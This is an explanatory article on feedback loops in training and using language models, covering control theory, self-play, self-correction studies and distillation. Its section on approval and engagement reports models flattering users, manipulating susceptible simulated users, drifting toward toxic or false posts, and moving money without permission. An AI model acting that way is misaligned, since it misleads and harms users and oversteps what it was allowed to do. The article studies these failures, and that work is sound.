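# Feedback loops and self-improvement in language models: distillation, self-training and model-generated data

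## Feedback in intelligent behaviour, and how language models are trained

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to everything that could come next. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model with further training to answer questions and follow instructions. Until a few years ago, people wrote nearly all the text that these models learned from, but much of it now comes from models. A small model can learn from a large model's answers, which researchers call distillation. A model can also learn from its own answers, once the good ones have been separated from the bad. Developers gather much of their training text from the public web, which now holds a great deal of writing by earlier models, so new models learn from old ones even if nobody plans it.

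In each case, a model's output becomes an input to training, which creates a feedback loop. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for the interest in such loops: expert-written training data is scarce and expensive, and human feedback may stop being informative once a model performs as well as the people who grade it. The research is very new. Of the 1,250 papers from 2024 onwards collected in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), 74% dated from 2026, though the search favoured recent work. The ideas about feedback behind this research are much older and come from engineering and psychology.

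### The control loop

*An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, Pearson's chapter in an engineering textbook, begins with the standard example of feedback, a household thermostat. Someone sets a goal, say 65°F. A sensor measures the room's temperature. A controller subtracts the measurement from the goal and opens the furnace's gas valve if the room is too cold. The furnace supplies heat faster than the house loses it, so the temperature climbs until it is slightly above the goal. The controller then shuts the valve, the house cools to slightly below the goal, and the cycle repeats. The loop consists of a goal, an action, a measured error and a correction, and it works without a weather forecast or any information about the thickness of the walls.

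A worked example in the same chapter shows how much measuring the error helps. A cruise control without feedback sets the throttle to the angle that gives 65 mph on a level road. On a hill with a 1% grade, the car slows by 5 mph and stays at that lower speed. If the controller instead reads the speedometer and opens the throttle by 10 degrees for every mph of shortfall, the same hill slows the car by about 0.05 mph, roughly a hundredth as much. However, on the level road the car settles about 1% below the desired speed, because this controller opens the throttle only when there is a shortfall. Stronger correction per unit of error shrinks both shortfalls. But when a loop takes time to respond, strong correction can make it unstable, as when a public-address system squeals because its microphone picks up its own loudspeakers.

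The loop also controls only what the sensor measures. If the thermostat hangs in a living room near a roaring fire, a person in the study can freeze while the reading stays at 68°F. In a story from the textbook, a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory was told to keep a thermometer reading below 300 degrees. The supervisor later found the batch dangerously hot and the worker holding the thermometer under a cold tap. Similarly, much of the trouble with training language models on scores comes from scores that improve when the quality they are meant to measure does not.

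In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) used the control loop to explain purpose. Their essay became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. It grew out of war work that Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. Wiener and Bigelow had been trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it.

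They define behaviour as purposeful when it may be interpreted as directed at a goal, a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation to another object or event. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition, but a clock does not, because its movement, though orderly, has no particular end state. They admitted that "may be interpreted" is vague and based their account instead on a mechanism, in which the margin of error between the present state and the goal steers the behaviour. They called this feedback negative because signals from the goal restrain output that would otherwise overshoot it. Positive feedback adds to the input without correcting the behaviour.

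Rosenblueth and colleagues held that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback at some time, though not necessarily during the action. A frog strikes at a fly too fast to correct its movement by sight, whereas a cat chasing a mouse steers throughout and runs toward where the mouse is going to be. Steering throughout works better, especially when the target moves, but it can fail badly. If a machine chasing a moving light overshoots, the light gives it a stronger signal to turn back, and if it overshoots again, the swings grow until it misses altogether. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum. When such a patient carries a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings more and more widely as it gets closer, and the water spills.

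The essay says little about learning. It remarks that a robot animal built by an engineer in 1943 would have "quite rudimentary" learning and memory. An ordinary thermostat that has run for ten years corrects a cold room exactly as it did on its first day. Learning requires the error to change whatever chooses the actions, and feedback has a much more mixed record there.

### When feedback teaches

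For much of their careers, Daniel Kahneman ran experiments in which expert intuition failed, while Gary Klein studied fire commanders and other professionals whose intuition worked. After several years of looking for points of disagreement, they concluded in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) that such judgements can be trusted under two conditions. The environment must contain valid cues, meaning stable relations between what a person can notice and what happens next. The person must also have prolonged practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

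Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could detect a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, using cues not yet described in the medical literature. People who pick stocks or make long-range political forecasts work without valid cues, so experience makes them confident without giving them much skill. A financial analyst may be in both positions, with ample feedback on short-term judgements but "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous" feedback on long-term ones, and may feel equally sure of both. Confidence is a poor guide here because it depends largely on how consistent the available information is, and weak evidence is very consistent when it repeats the same information.

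People can learn the wrong lesson even from prompt, clear feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing his hands between patients. The hunches kept coming true because his test was spreading the disease. The confirmations were therefore worthless as evidence, but he could not have discovered this from the experience itself.

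Field measurements of feedback are correspondingly uneven. Kluger and DeNisi's *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance* (1996) pooled 607 effect sizes, covering 23,663 observations, from studies that told people how well they were doing at a task. On average, the feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations, but more than a third of the interventions made it worse. Neither sampling error nor the difference between good and bad news explains this. In a later summary, Kluger and DeNisi report no evidence that feedback about success and feedback about failure have different effects on average.

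The content of the feedback explains some of the spread. *The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020) combined 994 effects from 435 studies in education. The average effect was similar, at 0.48 without outliers, and 17% of the effects were negative. The average was 0.24 for reward or punishment alone, 0.46 for telling learners whether they were right and what the correct answer was, and 0.99 for feedback that also helped them monitor their own work. The last figure comes from only 42 effects, and results within each group vary a lot, so the order is more reliable than the values. The averages are probably also somewhat too high, since effects were larger in journal articles than in dissertations (0.49 against 0.36), which suggests that disappointing results often go unpublished.

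Some of the harm in these studies probably comes from discouragement, and there is no reason to expect the same percentages in a machine. The conditions for learning should still apply to machines, because they concern information. Feedback must arrive soon enough for the learner to match it with the action that produced it. It must depend on that action and not on something else. It must also be valid, so that a better score means a better action. Board games meet these requirements unusually well, and machine learning made some of its early progress on them.

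### Programs that learned from their own games

Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, described a checkers program he had written for the IBM 704. The program looked several moves ahead, scored the positions it reached, and worked backwards, assuming that each side would choose its best move. The score was a weighted sum of features, such as the number of pieces and the freedom to move, and the program learned by changing the weights.

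Attempts to have one program learn while it played both sides mostly failed, so Samuel split it into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost, it received a black mark. After three black marks, Samuel assumed that Alpha had reached a dead end and had the program make a drastic change by setting Alpha's leading weight to zero. He could also intervene manually when the learning was clearly not working.

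The program found errors to learn from during a game by comparing its score for a position at the previous move with a score it got by looking ahead from the current position. The second score was more trustworthy, because a crude scoring rule matters less the further ahead the program looks. If the later score was higher, the earlier one had been too low, and the program gave more weight to the features that had counted in the position's favour. If the later score was lower, it gave them less weight. With 8 or 10 hours of play, the program could learn to beat the man who wrote it. Samuel's follow-up, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, reported great improvement from newer techniques, but the program still could not outplay the masters.

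Two of the problems Samuel met are relevant to every later system of this kind. In his first experiments, the program compared a new score with one computed before the latest change to its weights. The weights began to oscillate, which Samuel likened to the instability that long delays cause in an electrical feedback loop. He fixed this by recomputing the old score with the new weights before comparing the two. Delay therefore does harm in a machine too, although it is measured in updates rather than seconds. The second problem concerned the goal, because Samuel set by hand the rule that having more pieces than the opponent is good. He noted that with the sign reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, and learning would make it better at giving its pieces away.

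TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, replaced the weighted sum with a neural network, a function with many adjustable weights. The network estimated the chances of winning from each position. After each move, training adjusted the previous estimate toward the new one, and at the end of the game it adjusted the last estimate toward the actual result. According to MIT's course page *TD-Gammon*, the reward was +100 for a win, −100 for a loss and 0 at every other point, and the program played 1.5 million games against itself. Its weights were random at the start, so its strategy was too. Tesauro, in *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play*, reported that a network given only a raw description of the board reached a strong intermediate level. When he added features designed by people, it came very close to the best human players, so a good part of its final strength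 came from human knowledge of the game.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned Go without such features. Its network took a board position and output a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. Before each move, the program used the network to guide a search through many possible continuations, which produced better move probabilities than the network alone. Training then moved the network's probabilities toward those from the search, and its estimate of the winner toward the actual result. In effect, the network with search was a teacher for the network alone. After three days of play against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

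None of these programs needed a person to grade its moves, but each had an external check in the rules of its game. Tesauro's *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995) points out that a computer can easily simulate the board, the legal moves, the end of the game and the outcome. Much of the training signal in TD-Gammon came from the network's own estimates, each correcting the one before. These estimates could agree with one another and still be wrong. Only the result of each game was independent of them, and a player can improve that result only by winning. Samuel chose checkers partly because its rules are definite and known, and he observed that many economically important problems lack such rules. Most of the tasks people give language models lack them too.

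### How training changes a language model

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A neural network uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. After "The capital of France is", a good model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.9. To write, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation.

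Training needs a measured error, and for language models the usual one is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. This is the loss:

loss = −log p(actual next token, given the preceding tokens)

A probability of 0.9 for the right token gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The training algorithm calculates whether a small increase in each of the network's weights would raise or lower the loss. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

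Pre-training repeats this step over trillions of tokens of web pages, books and computer code. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of text, but it may well follow a question with more questions. Fine-tuning on examples applies the same loss to a much smaller collection of prompts, each paired with a response worth copying. In both cases the model learns by imitation, and every token of the training text supplies a correction.

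An imitator can outperform the original. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 experiment in which the psychologist Lewis Goldberg fitted a simple statistical formula to the diagnoses of each of 29 clinicians. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they copied. A clinician may reach different conclusions about the same case on two occasions, while the formula applies the clinician's general rule consistently.

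In reinforcement learning there is no text to copy. The model writes a response of its own, something gives the response a score, and this score, the reward, determines how the weights change. In a simple version:

change in weights ∝ (reward − average reward) × gradient of log p(response)

The gradient is the direction in which to move the weights to make the response more likely. Training therefore makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. A response of several thousand tokens may receive only one reward, which does not show which step went wrong. In that respect it resembles the rewards given without further information, which helped pupils least in the studies Wisniewski and colleagues combined, though a model can partly compensate by making an enormous number of attempts.

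The reward can come from a verifier, a check that does not depend on a model's judgment: a proof checker, a suite of software tests, or a known solution. It can also come from a judge, a model that scores answers and can be wrong. Human preferences usually enter training through a judge. People compare pairs of answers, a model learns to predict which one they prefer, and that model then scores new answers. Chen and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, reserving "verifier" for checks that are guaranteed to be sound. In the papers they surveyed, systems with stronger checks showed more improvement, with the most from formal verifiers and the least from a model's assessment of itself. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since a program can pass every test in a suite and still contain a bug that no test covers.

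Training methods also differ in whose text the model learns from. In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule by which a learner chooses its actions, and a language model's policy is its next-token probabilities. On-policy training uses text that the model has just written, while off-policy training uses text from a person or another model. Samuel's program used both kinds of data. It played its own games, and it also followed records of masters' games, proposing a move at each point and then making the recorded one. Off-policy text can contain good continuations that the model would never have found, but it seldom includes the situations that the model's own mistakes create, which the model will have to handle later.

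To measure how far one set of next-token probabilities, P, lies from another, Q, researchers use the KL divergence, which is zero when the two agree everywhere and generally changes when P and Q trade places:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₓ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) )

### Three questions for every loop

A method's name often gives little idea of how it works. Yang and colleagues count a process as self-improvement if it runs without continuous human supervision, even when a separate teacher model or verifier supplies the corrections. Chen and colleagues object that words such as "self-refine", "self-reward" and "self-play" cover very different ambitions, and they sort the field by what a system improves and who validates the improvement. Adding the source of the attempts gives three useful questions: who or what produces the attempt, what judges it, and what the correction changes.

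A training set-up is a closed loop when the model being trained supplies all the supervision and nothing outside the model checks it. Control engineers use the term more broadly, for any system that measures its output and feeds the measurement back, such as a thermostat. The table applies the three questions to some of the cases above.

| Loop | What produces the attempt | What judges it | What the correction changes |
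|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | The furnace | A thermometer reading, compared with the set temperature | The gas valve, until the next reading |
| Typhoid physician | The physician's hunch | The patient's later illness, which the physician caused | The physician's trust in the next hunch |
| TD-Gammon | The network, playing both sides | The network's next estimate, and the rules at the end of the game | The network's weights |
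| Pre-training | The model's next-token probabilities | The token that came next in existing text | The model's weights |
| Reinforcement learning with a verifier | The model's own response | A proof checker, a test suite or a known solution | The model's weights |
| Reinforcement learning with a judge | The model's own response | A model's score | The model's weights, and in some systems the judge's as well |

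## Feedback while a model is in use

A model's weights usually stay fixed after release, but the model can still respond to feedback because its next-token probabilities depend on all the preceding text. If a user or a program adds the model's answer to the prompt, along with a comment on what is wrong with the answer, the model will probably write something different, even though its weights have not changed.

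### Revision without outside information

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known form of this loop. One model, given a different prompt for each step, drafts an answer, criticises it, and rewrites it with the earlier drafts and criticisms included in the prompt. It repeats the criticism and rewriting for up to four rounds. In one example, the model drafts a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N one at a time, criticises it as slow, and rewrites it to use a formula instead. With GPT-4, the preference score for conversational replies rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, but accuracy on school maths problems rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. The feedback on the maths answers seldom identified a mistake, and ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of the problems.

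In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Cassano and colleagues, 2023), the model writes a short note on what went wrong after a failed attempt, and the note goes into the prompt for the next attempt. This requires a way to tell that an attempt failed. In the question-answering experiments, the experimenters compared the model's answer with the correct one.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested the loop with and without that help. They asked models to answer a question, review the answer and answer again. In the table, GSM8K is a set of school maths problems and CommonSenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

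| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | When the loop stops at a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

In the last column, a review could correct a wrong answer but not change a right one. Without the correct answers, the models had to choose which answers to keep, and they chose badly. Each GPT-4 row covers 200 questions, so its drop on maths is a difference of 13 questions. But accuracy fell for all four models tested, and Llama 2's fell from 62.0% to 36.5% on the same maths problems. The review prompt probably caused GPT-3.5's sharp drop on CommonSenseQA. The wrong options are often loosely relevant to the question, so asking the model to look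 for problems pushes it towards a different option.

Huang and colleagues also questioned some of the earlier gains. One Self-Refine task was to write a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts, and the feedback prompt explained the task better than the drafting prompt. With a clearer drafting prompt, the first draft scored 81.8% and revision lowered the score to 75.1%. Extra attempts can also improve accuracy without any criticism. Copies of a model that debated maths problems reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses, while a majority vote among nine separate answers reached 88.2%.

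Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the trade-off as a formula. If *a* is the accuracy of the first answers, *r* the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and *h* the share of right answers that it spoils, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × h

When a model that is right half the time revises its answers, its accuracy rises if it corrects a larger share of its wrong answers than it spoils of its right ones. At 90% accuracy, the share corrected must be more than nine times the share spoiled. Strong models may also have harder mistakes left to correct. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), the most accurate of three models, at 94%, corrected 16.7% of its errors, while the weaker two corrected 26.8% and 29.1%. Correcting 16.7% of its errors would raise the strongest model's accuracy by at most about one percentage point, and spoiling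 just over 1% of its right answers would cancel that gain.

Results with newer models are mixed. Zhang let 29 open models reconsider their answers. Accuracy fell in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no questions about a passage, in 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and in 9 of 26 on questions about whether a causal claim follows from given correlations. On the yes-or-no questions, accuracy fell further when the prompt invited the model more forcefully to switch. There were also large gains, but some should be treated with caution. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K, but Meta has reported about 84% for that model on the same test, so something other than arithmetic probably lowered the score of its first answers.

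Models revise their answers unaided most successfully when they can check them against the question. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) used a logic problem in which the model must choose true or false for each variable so that every condition on a list holds. Finding such a combination can be very hard, but checking one only requires testing each condition in turn. All five models improved. Mistral Large, for example, rose from 34.6% to 65.0%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 75.6% to 93.6%. Revision changed at most 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong, compared with up to 13.25% on the reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. On multiple-choice reasoning questions, two of the five models ended slightly worse than they began. The study compared revised answers with a single first answer, so part of the gain may come simply from a second try.

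More structured revision may also help. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), the model judges its answer, looks for the step that went wrong, and writes a new continuation from there. Its judgments were correct 70–87% of the time, and the loop corrected more answers than it made wrong. But the model became worse at recognising right answers the longer they stayed in the loop.

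### Feedback from tests, tools and searches

A compiler or a test can give the model information that was in neither the question nor the model's answer. Zhang and Kothari (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, describe one such case with o4-mini, a small OpenAI model. The task was to write a program that makes all the numbers in a list equal at the lowest total cost. Each step adds 1 either to a single number or to two different numbers at once, and the two kinds of step have separate costs. If the paired step costs little enough, raising every number above the largest one in the original list can lower the total.

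The first program passed 98.3% of the tests. It failed on the list 55, 52, 29, 11, where a single step, which raises one number by 1, costs 18, and a paired step, which raises two numbers by 1 each, costs 2. The model received the failed test, the program's answer of 122 and the correct answer of 118. The program had found the cost of raising every number to 63 and missed the lower cost of raising them to 62, which takes 50 paired steps and one single step.

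The second program considered more values around that point and got this list right, but it failed on 60, 19, 53, 31, 57, with prices of 60 for a single addition and 2 for a pair. It returned 144 instead of 90. Raising every number to 61 takes 85 additions, so one has to be made singly, while raising them to 62 takes 90, which can all be made in pairs. The third program dropped the conditions that had ruled out some values, compared five candidates every time, and passed every test.

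Both messages contained a specific case and the size of the error. On another problem, DeepSeek-R1 wrote ten programs that all ran too slowly, and the message contained only an instruction to make the algorithm faster. Across the experiment's 32 hard problems, the next program passed more tests about a third of the time after a wrong answer and about a fifth of the time after a program that ran too slowly.

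Detailed error messages can be especially useful when a model writes in an unfamiliar programming language. In *Compiler-Guided Inference-Time Adaptation*, Li and Krishnamachari (2026) tested GPT-5 on 56 exercises in Idris, a rare language with strict rules. It solved 22 on the first attempt, 27 after up to five rounds with failed tests from the exercise website, and 34 when given the language's manual. With up to 20 rounds of compiler errors and failed tests, it solved 54. Most repairs to difficult programs addressed compiler errors, and few addressed the logic of the solution.

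For factual questions, a search engine can provide similar feedback. In *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT looked up evidence for its answers and revised them, which raised its average score on three question-answering tests by 7.7 points. Search is a weaker check than a compiler because a page may be wrong or irrelevant, and the model has to judge that itself.

Li and Krishnamachari did not test 20 attempts without the error messages, so their gain includes whatever GPT-5 would have achieved by trying again. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of retrying from that of feedback. Models had up to ten attempts at programming-contest problems, and an automatic check ended the run at the first right answer. With no comments between attempts, the share solved rose by an average of 17.8 percentage points.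 It rose by 23.8 points with comments from the same model and by 35.1 with comments from the most helpful model available. The commenting models could see test results. Retrying alone therefore accounted for about half of the largest gain, though it relied on an outside check to identify right answers. The 35.1-point figure is also slightly inflated, because the experimenters picked the best commenter for each model after seeing the results.

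Very small models may gain no more from feedback than from starting afresh. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, took 290 cases in which a model of 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights had failed a programming task eight times, and gave the model four more attempts. The models solved 8 cases when shown only their failed program, 26 when also shown the test results, and 26 when they started afresh. It seems that seeing the failed program made the models more likely to repeat their mistake, and that the test results offset this.

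Even where feedback helps, most of the benefit comes early. In *Is Three the Magic Number?*, Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026) ran six code-repair set-ups with three models for up to ten rounds, and most of the improvement came in the first three or four.

### Approval and engagement

Users also give models feedback, but a rating usually records how the user felt about an answer at the time. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the update made it flatter people, confirm their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

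In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI did not report how much each change contributed, so the ratings may be only part of the cause.

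When users describe bad business plans, praise may earn a thumbs-up more often than a warning does. Training on those ratings then makes praise more likely for all users. If a business fails a year later, nobody goes back to change the rating. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found a preference for flattery in experiments with about 1,600 people. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends, yet they rated its answers as better and trusted it more.

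OpenAI's checks before release had a similar weakness. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the model anyway. None of its release tests measured sycophancy.

Side effects can also grow while the weights stay fixed. Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, had models write social media posts, see which earlier posts did better, and try to improve on them. Over repeated rounds the posts became more engaging but also more toxic, although nobody had asked for toxicity. In another experiment, the feedback came from error messages. A model that had to pay a bill from an account with too little money could respond to the error by moving money from another account without permission. A test of only the first response would miss both problems,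 which appear after several rounds. The audience and the bank were simulated, so the experiments show that feedback can cause these problems but not how common they are in real use.

Later experiments found similar side effects when feedback changes the weights. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating the others normally. An average over all users could easily hide this. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated audiences. On social media tasks, a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, despite instructions to stay truthful. Both experiments again used simulated people. The GPT-4o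 episode is better evidence that such a problem can reach real users, although its exact cause is less clear.

### Which improvements last

If a user asks in a new conversation for a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N, the model may well begin with the slow version again. Chen and colleagues order methods by how long their effects last. A revised answer improves only the current exchange. Some experimental systems update weights during use, with changes that typically last for a session. Notes, tools and stored instructions can accumulate indefinitely, because the software around the model loads them into later prompts.

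Chen and colleagues cite a benchmark of "skills", which are written procedures, often with code, that a model can load for relevant tasks. Skills written by people raised success rates by 16.2 percentage points, while skills written by models brought no measurable gain. A bad skill does more damage than a bad answer, because the model repeats the mistake in every later task that uses the skill, and other systems may copy it.

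Changes to the released weights reach every user and last until the developer replaces those weights, as the flattery in GPT-4o did. Developers can make good revisions last in the same way by training the model, or a different one, on answers that passed a test or that the original model judged to be good.

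## Training a small model on a large model's predictions and answers

A better model is usually the easiest source of good answers for training another model. Better models tend to be larger, which makes them slow and expensive to run, so developers often use a large model (the teacher) to train a smaller one (the student) for everyday use.

Training a small model to imitate a larger one is an older idea than chatbots. In the early 2000s, the most accurate classifiers (programs that sort things into categories) were often ensembles, which combined the predictions of hundreds or thousands of simpler classifiers. In *Model Compression*, Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) pointed out that an ensemble needs too much storage for a hand-held organiser and too much computing power for a hearing aid. They trained a single small model to imitate the ensemble, usually with little loss of accuracy.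 The ensemble's predictions served as labels, so nobody had to label the small model's training examples by hand.

### Soft targets and temperature

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, generalized the method and called it distillation. They argued that the probabilities a trained network gives to wrong answers contain useful information. For example, a network that classifies photographs may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance of its being a carrot. The label "BMW" doesn't contain this information. They called the teacher's full set of probabilities soft targets and the single right answer a hard target.

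The same applies to the next token in a text. Suppose a training sentence reads "She poured the coffee into a mug". Ordinary training makes "mug" more likely and every other token less likely, including "cup", which would have been just as good. A teacher might give "cup" a probability of 0.5, "mug" 0.3 and "sock" almost nothing. A student can learn in one step from these probabilities what it would otherwise have to learn from many similar sentences with different endings.

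If pᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i and qᵢ is the student's, the loss is

soft-target loss = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

The student can be trained to minimise the cross-entropy between the teacher's predictions and its own. When the teacher puts all its probability on one token, this is the ordinary training loss. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) notes that the loss equals KL(teacher ‖ student) plus an amount that depends only on the teacher. Lowering the loss therefore moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

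A network does not produce probabilities directly. It first computes a score zᵢ for each option and then converts the scores:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal. In the example below, the teacher's scores for three options are 2, 1 and 0, and the right answer is A. The last two columns show how strongly, and in which direction, training pushes each of the student's scores at temperature 1. This push equals the target probability minus the student's current probability.

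| Option | Teacher's score | Teacher's probability, T = 1 | Teacher's probability, T = 2 | Student's current probability | Push from the label "A" | Push from the soft targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.50 | +0.50 | +0.17 |
| B | 1 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.01 |
| C | 0 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.16 |

Training on the label pushes the wrong answers B and C down equally, whereas training on the soft targets pushes C down and leaves B almost where it is, because the teacher gives B a much higher probability than C.

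Temperature matters most when the teacher is very confident. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 2 that a network considers a 3 with probability 10⁻⁶ and a 7 with probability 10⁻⁹, while for another 2 the reverse may be true. These probabilities show which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s, but they are too small to affect the loss. At a temperature of 20, for the first 2, the 3 would receive about half as much probability as the 2, and the 7 about a third as much. The student trains at the same high temperature and uses a temperature of 1 after training.

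At very high temperatures, distillation amounts to copying the teacher's scores. Training pushes each of the student's scores by (pᵢ − qᵢ)/T, where pᵢ and qᵢ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for option i and T is the temperature. When T is large, the scores divided by T are small, so exp(x) is close to 1 + x. If the teacher's scores vᵢ and the student's scores zᵢ each average zero over N options, the push becomes roughly (vᵢ − zᵢ)/(N × T²). Caruana's group had matched scores in this way. The drawback is that the student also learns to copy very low scores, which may be mostly noise. In the digit experiments, students with at least 300 units in each layer did about equally well at any temperature above 8, but students with only 30 units per layer did best at temperatures between 2.5 and 4.

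The T² in that formula also means that the soft targets have less and less influence as the temperature rises. Developers who combine them with ordinary training therefore multiply the soft-target loss by T²:

total loss = (1 − λ) × ordinary loss + λ × T² × soft-target loss

Here λ sets the balance between the teacher's predictions and the correct answers. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a small weight on the correct answers. A small student cannot match the teacher exactly, and it helps if its errors are in the direction of the correct answer.

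In small experiments on digit images, a large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large network's soft targets, it made only 74. The large network was trained on images shifted by up to two pixels, and the smaller one apparently learned some tolerance to shifts from its soft targets, although its own training images were unshifted. The comparison probably favours distillation slightly, because the network with 146 errors was trained without the usual safeguards against memorising its training set.

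In another test, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, mostly because it had learned that 3 is almost never the answer. After the researchers raised the one number that controls how readily the student answers 3, it misread only 14. They chose the adjustment that worked best on the test images, so the result looks somewhat better than it would on new images. Still, the student's only information about threes in training came from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher had given to images of other digits.

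Distillation also helped with a speech recogniser from Google's voice search. A single network trained in the usual way classified 58.9% of short slices of sound correctly. Ten such networks together reached 61.1%, and a single network distilled from the ten reached 60.8%.

### Learning from the teacher's text

Unlike a classifier, which gives one answer, a translation program or a chatbot writes a sequence of words, each of which depends on the ones before. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) tried two ways of distilling a translation program. In word-level distillation, the student matched the teacher's probabilities at each word of a human translation. In sequence-level distillation, the teacher translated all the training sentences, and the student trained on these translations as if people had written them.

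The table shows their English-to-German results in BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. A model can translate quickly by choosing the most likely word at each step, or more slowly by keeping the five most likely partial translations at each step.

| Model | Likeliest word at each step | Five partial translations |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 221 million weights | 17.7 | 19.5 |
| Student, 84 million weights, ordinary training | 14.7 | 17.6 |
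| Student with the teacher's probabilities | 15.4 | 17.7 |
| Student with the teacher's translations | 18.9 | 19.0 |

The student trained on the teacher's translations came close to the teacher's best score even with the quick decoding method, and it ran ten times as fast on a graphics processor. Training on these translations did not always beat word-level distillation. On a much smaller set of Thai sentences, the two methods scored about the same when decoding kept five partial translations at a time.

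A small model can learn more from one translation written by its teacher than from the teacher's full set of probabilities. Kim and Rush suggest that representing every acceptable translation of a sentence wastes a small model's limited capacity, and that training on the teacher's text lets it concentrate on one. Consistent with this, their student's most likely translation held 16.9% of its total probability, compared with 0.9% after ordinary training. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Non-autoregressive Machine Translation* (2019) describes the method as distillation over whole sentences with the temperature close to zero, since only the most likely sentence remains. Kim and Rush's student translated better but became worse at predicting the words of human translations, so a model's loss on human text is an imperfect guide to the quality of its writing.

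However, soft targets contain far more information per position than written answers do. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, soft targets give the student 100,000 probabilities at each position, while a written answer gives it one token. If the teacher samples each token from these probabilities, a student would need dozens of answers to the same prompt to learn proportions such as 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and millions to learn about a probability of 10⁻⁶.

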